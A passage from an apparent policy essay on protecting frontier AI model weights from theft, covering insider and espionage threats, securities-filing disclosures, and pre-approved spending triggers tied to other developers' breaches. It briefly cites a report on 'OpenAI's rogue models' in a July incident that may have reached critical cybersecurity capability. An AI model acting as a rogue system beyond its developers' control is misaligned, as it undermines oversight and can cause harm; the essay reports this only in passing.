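These measures are directly relevant to weight theft, since an insider can get past many technical controls. But the July incidents don't seem to have prompted them. In August 2025, OpenAI hired someone with nearly 24 years at the FBI to run its corporate security, and Anthropic set up a national security advisory council the same year. Constantin links the wider concern to espionage cases, including a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room.

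Anthropic warns in the filing for its stock market listing that people have sought jobs at the company under false identities and that it expects more to try. Such attempts are precursors of theft, and Anthropic disclosed them because companies that sell shares have to describe their risks. Securities law may produce better warnings about spies than any of the AI incident laws, though a risk factor in a filing gives other developers few details to check.

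Outsiders can't measure the incidents' effect unless the developers publish what they spent on protecting weights before and after July. In December, security reviews still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Only five months had passed, so even a developer that had started on SL4 in July would have been far from finished. The incidents may still lead developers to protect weights better, but they haven't visibly done so yet.

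### Deciding before the news arrives

A developer can commit in advance to how it will respond to other companies' breaches, just as it can for a red team's results. OpenAI already has such a policy for dangerous capabilities. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, if OpenAI develops a model with "critical" capabilities, it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a matching standard.

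The July incident tested that policy. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Fortune, 2026) reports that, according to outside experts, the models appeared to have reached the critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI didn't answer directly when Fortune asked whether they had. The definition may have left room for doubt, but the company was also assessing its own models at the time when the answer would do it the most harm. The policy has another gap, because controls take much longer to build than to specify.

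A spending trigger for weight security should depend on facts that someone outside the company can check. A developer might adopt something like this, with invented amounts:

| What happens at another organization | What the developer does within a week | Money the board has already approved |
|---|---|---|
| A shared supplier reports a breach | Restricts the connection and searches its logs | $1 million for outside investigators |
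| An intruder gets far enough to read a developer's weights | Has testers try the same route against a decoy | $20 million for whichever controls fail |
| Someone takes any frontier developer's weights | Cuts access to its own weights to the minimum needed | $200 million to bring forward its SL4 work |

Someone other than the executives who would have to find the money should decide whether an event counts. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* explains that in American nuclear power, an event is called a near miss when it raises the risk of core damage enough for the regulator to send an inspection team. The plant's owner doesn't choose the label. An AI developer could give the decision to its testing firm or to a neutral analyst at an information-sharing body.

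Triggers tied to a developer's own near misses need more care. If reporting a near miss delays a product launch, other teams will press the security team to call the event something else. That pressure is less likely if the trigger gives the security team money. Triggers tied to other companies' incidents avoid most of the problem. They might also encourage disclosure slightly, since a developer that admits to a near miss would know that its rivals had to spend money too.

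Even a good trigger saves only the time the developer would otherwise spend deciding. At 0.3 thefts a year, eliminating a six-month decision raises the chance of reaching SL4 without a theft from 41 to 47 percent. Finishing a year of the work before the warning raises it further, to 64 percent. A trigger also does nothing if other organizations keep their incidents secret. The board should therefore also set a date, perhaps six months away, on which it will release the money for the slowest work even if no one has reported a breach.
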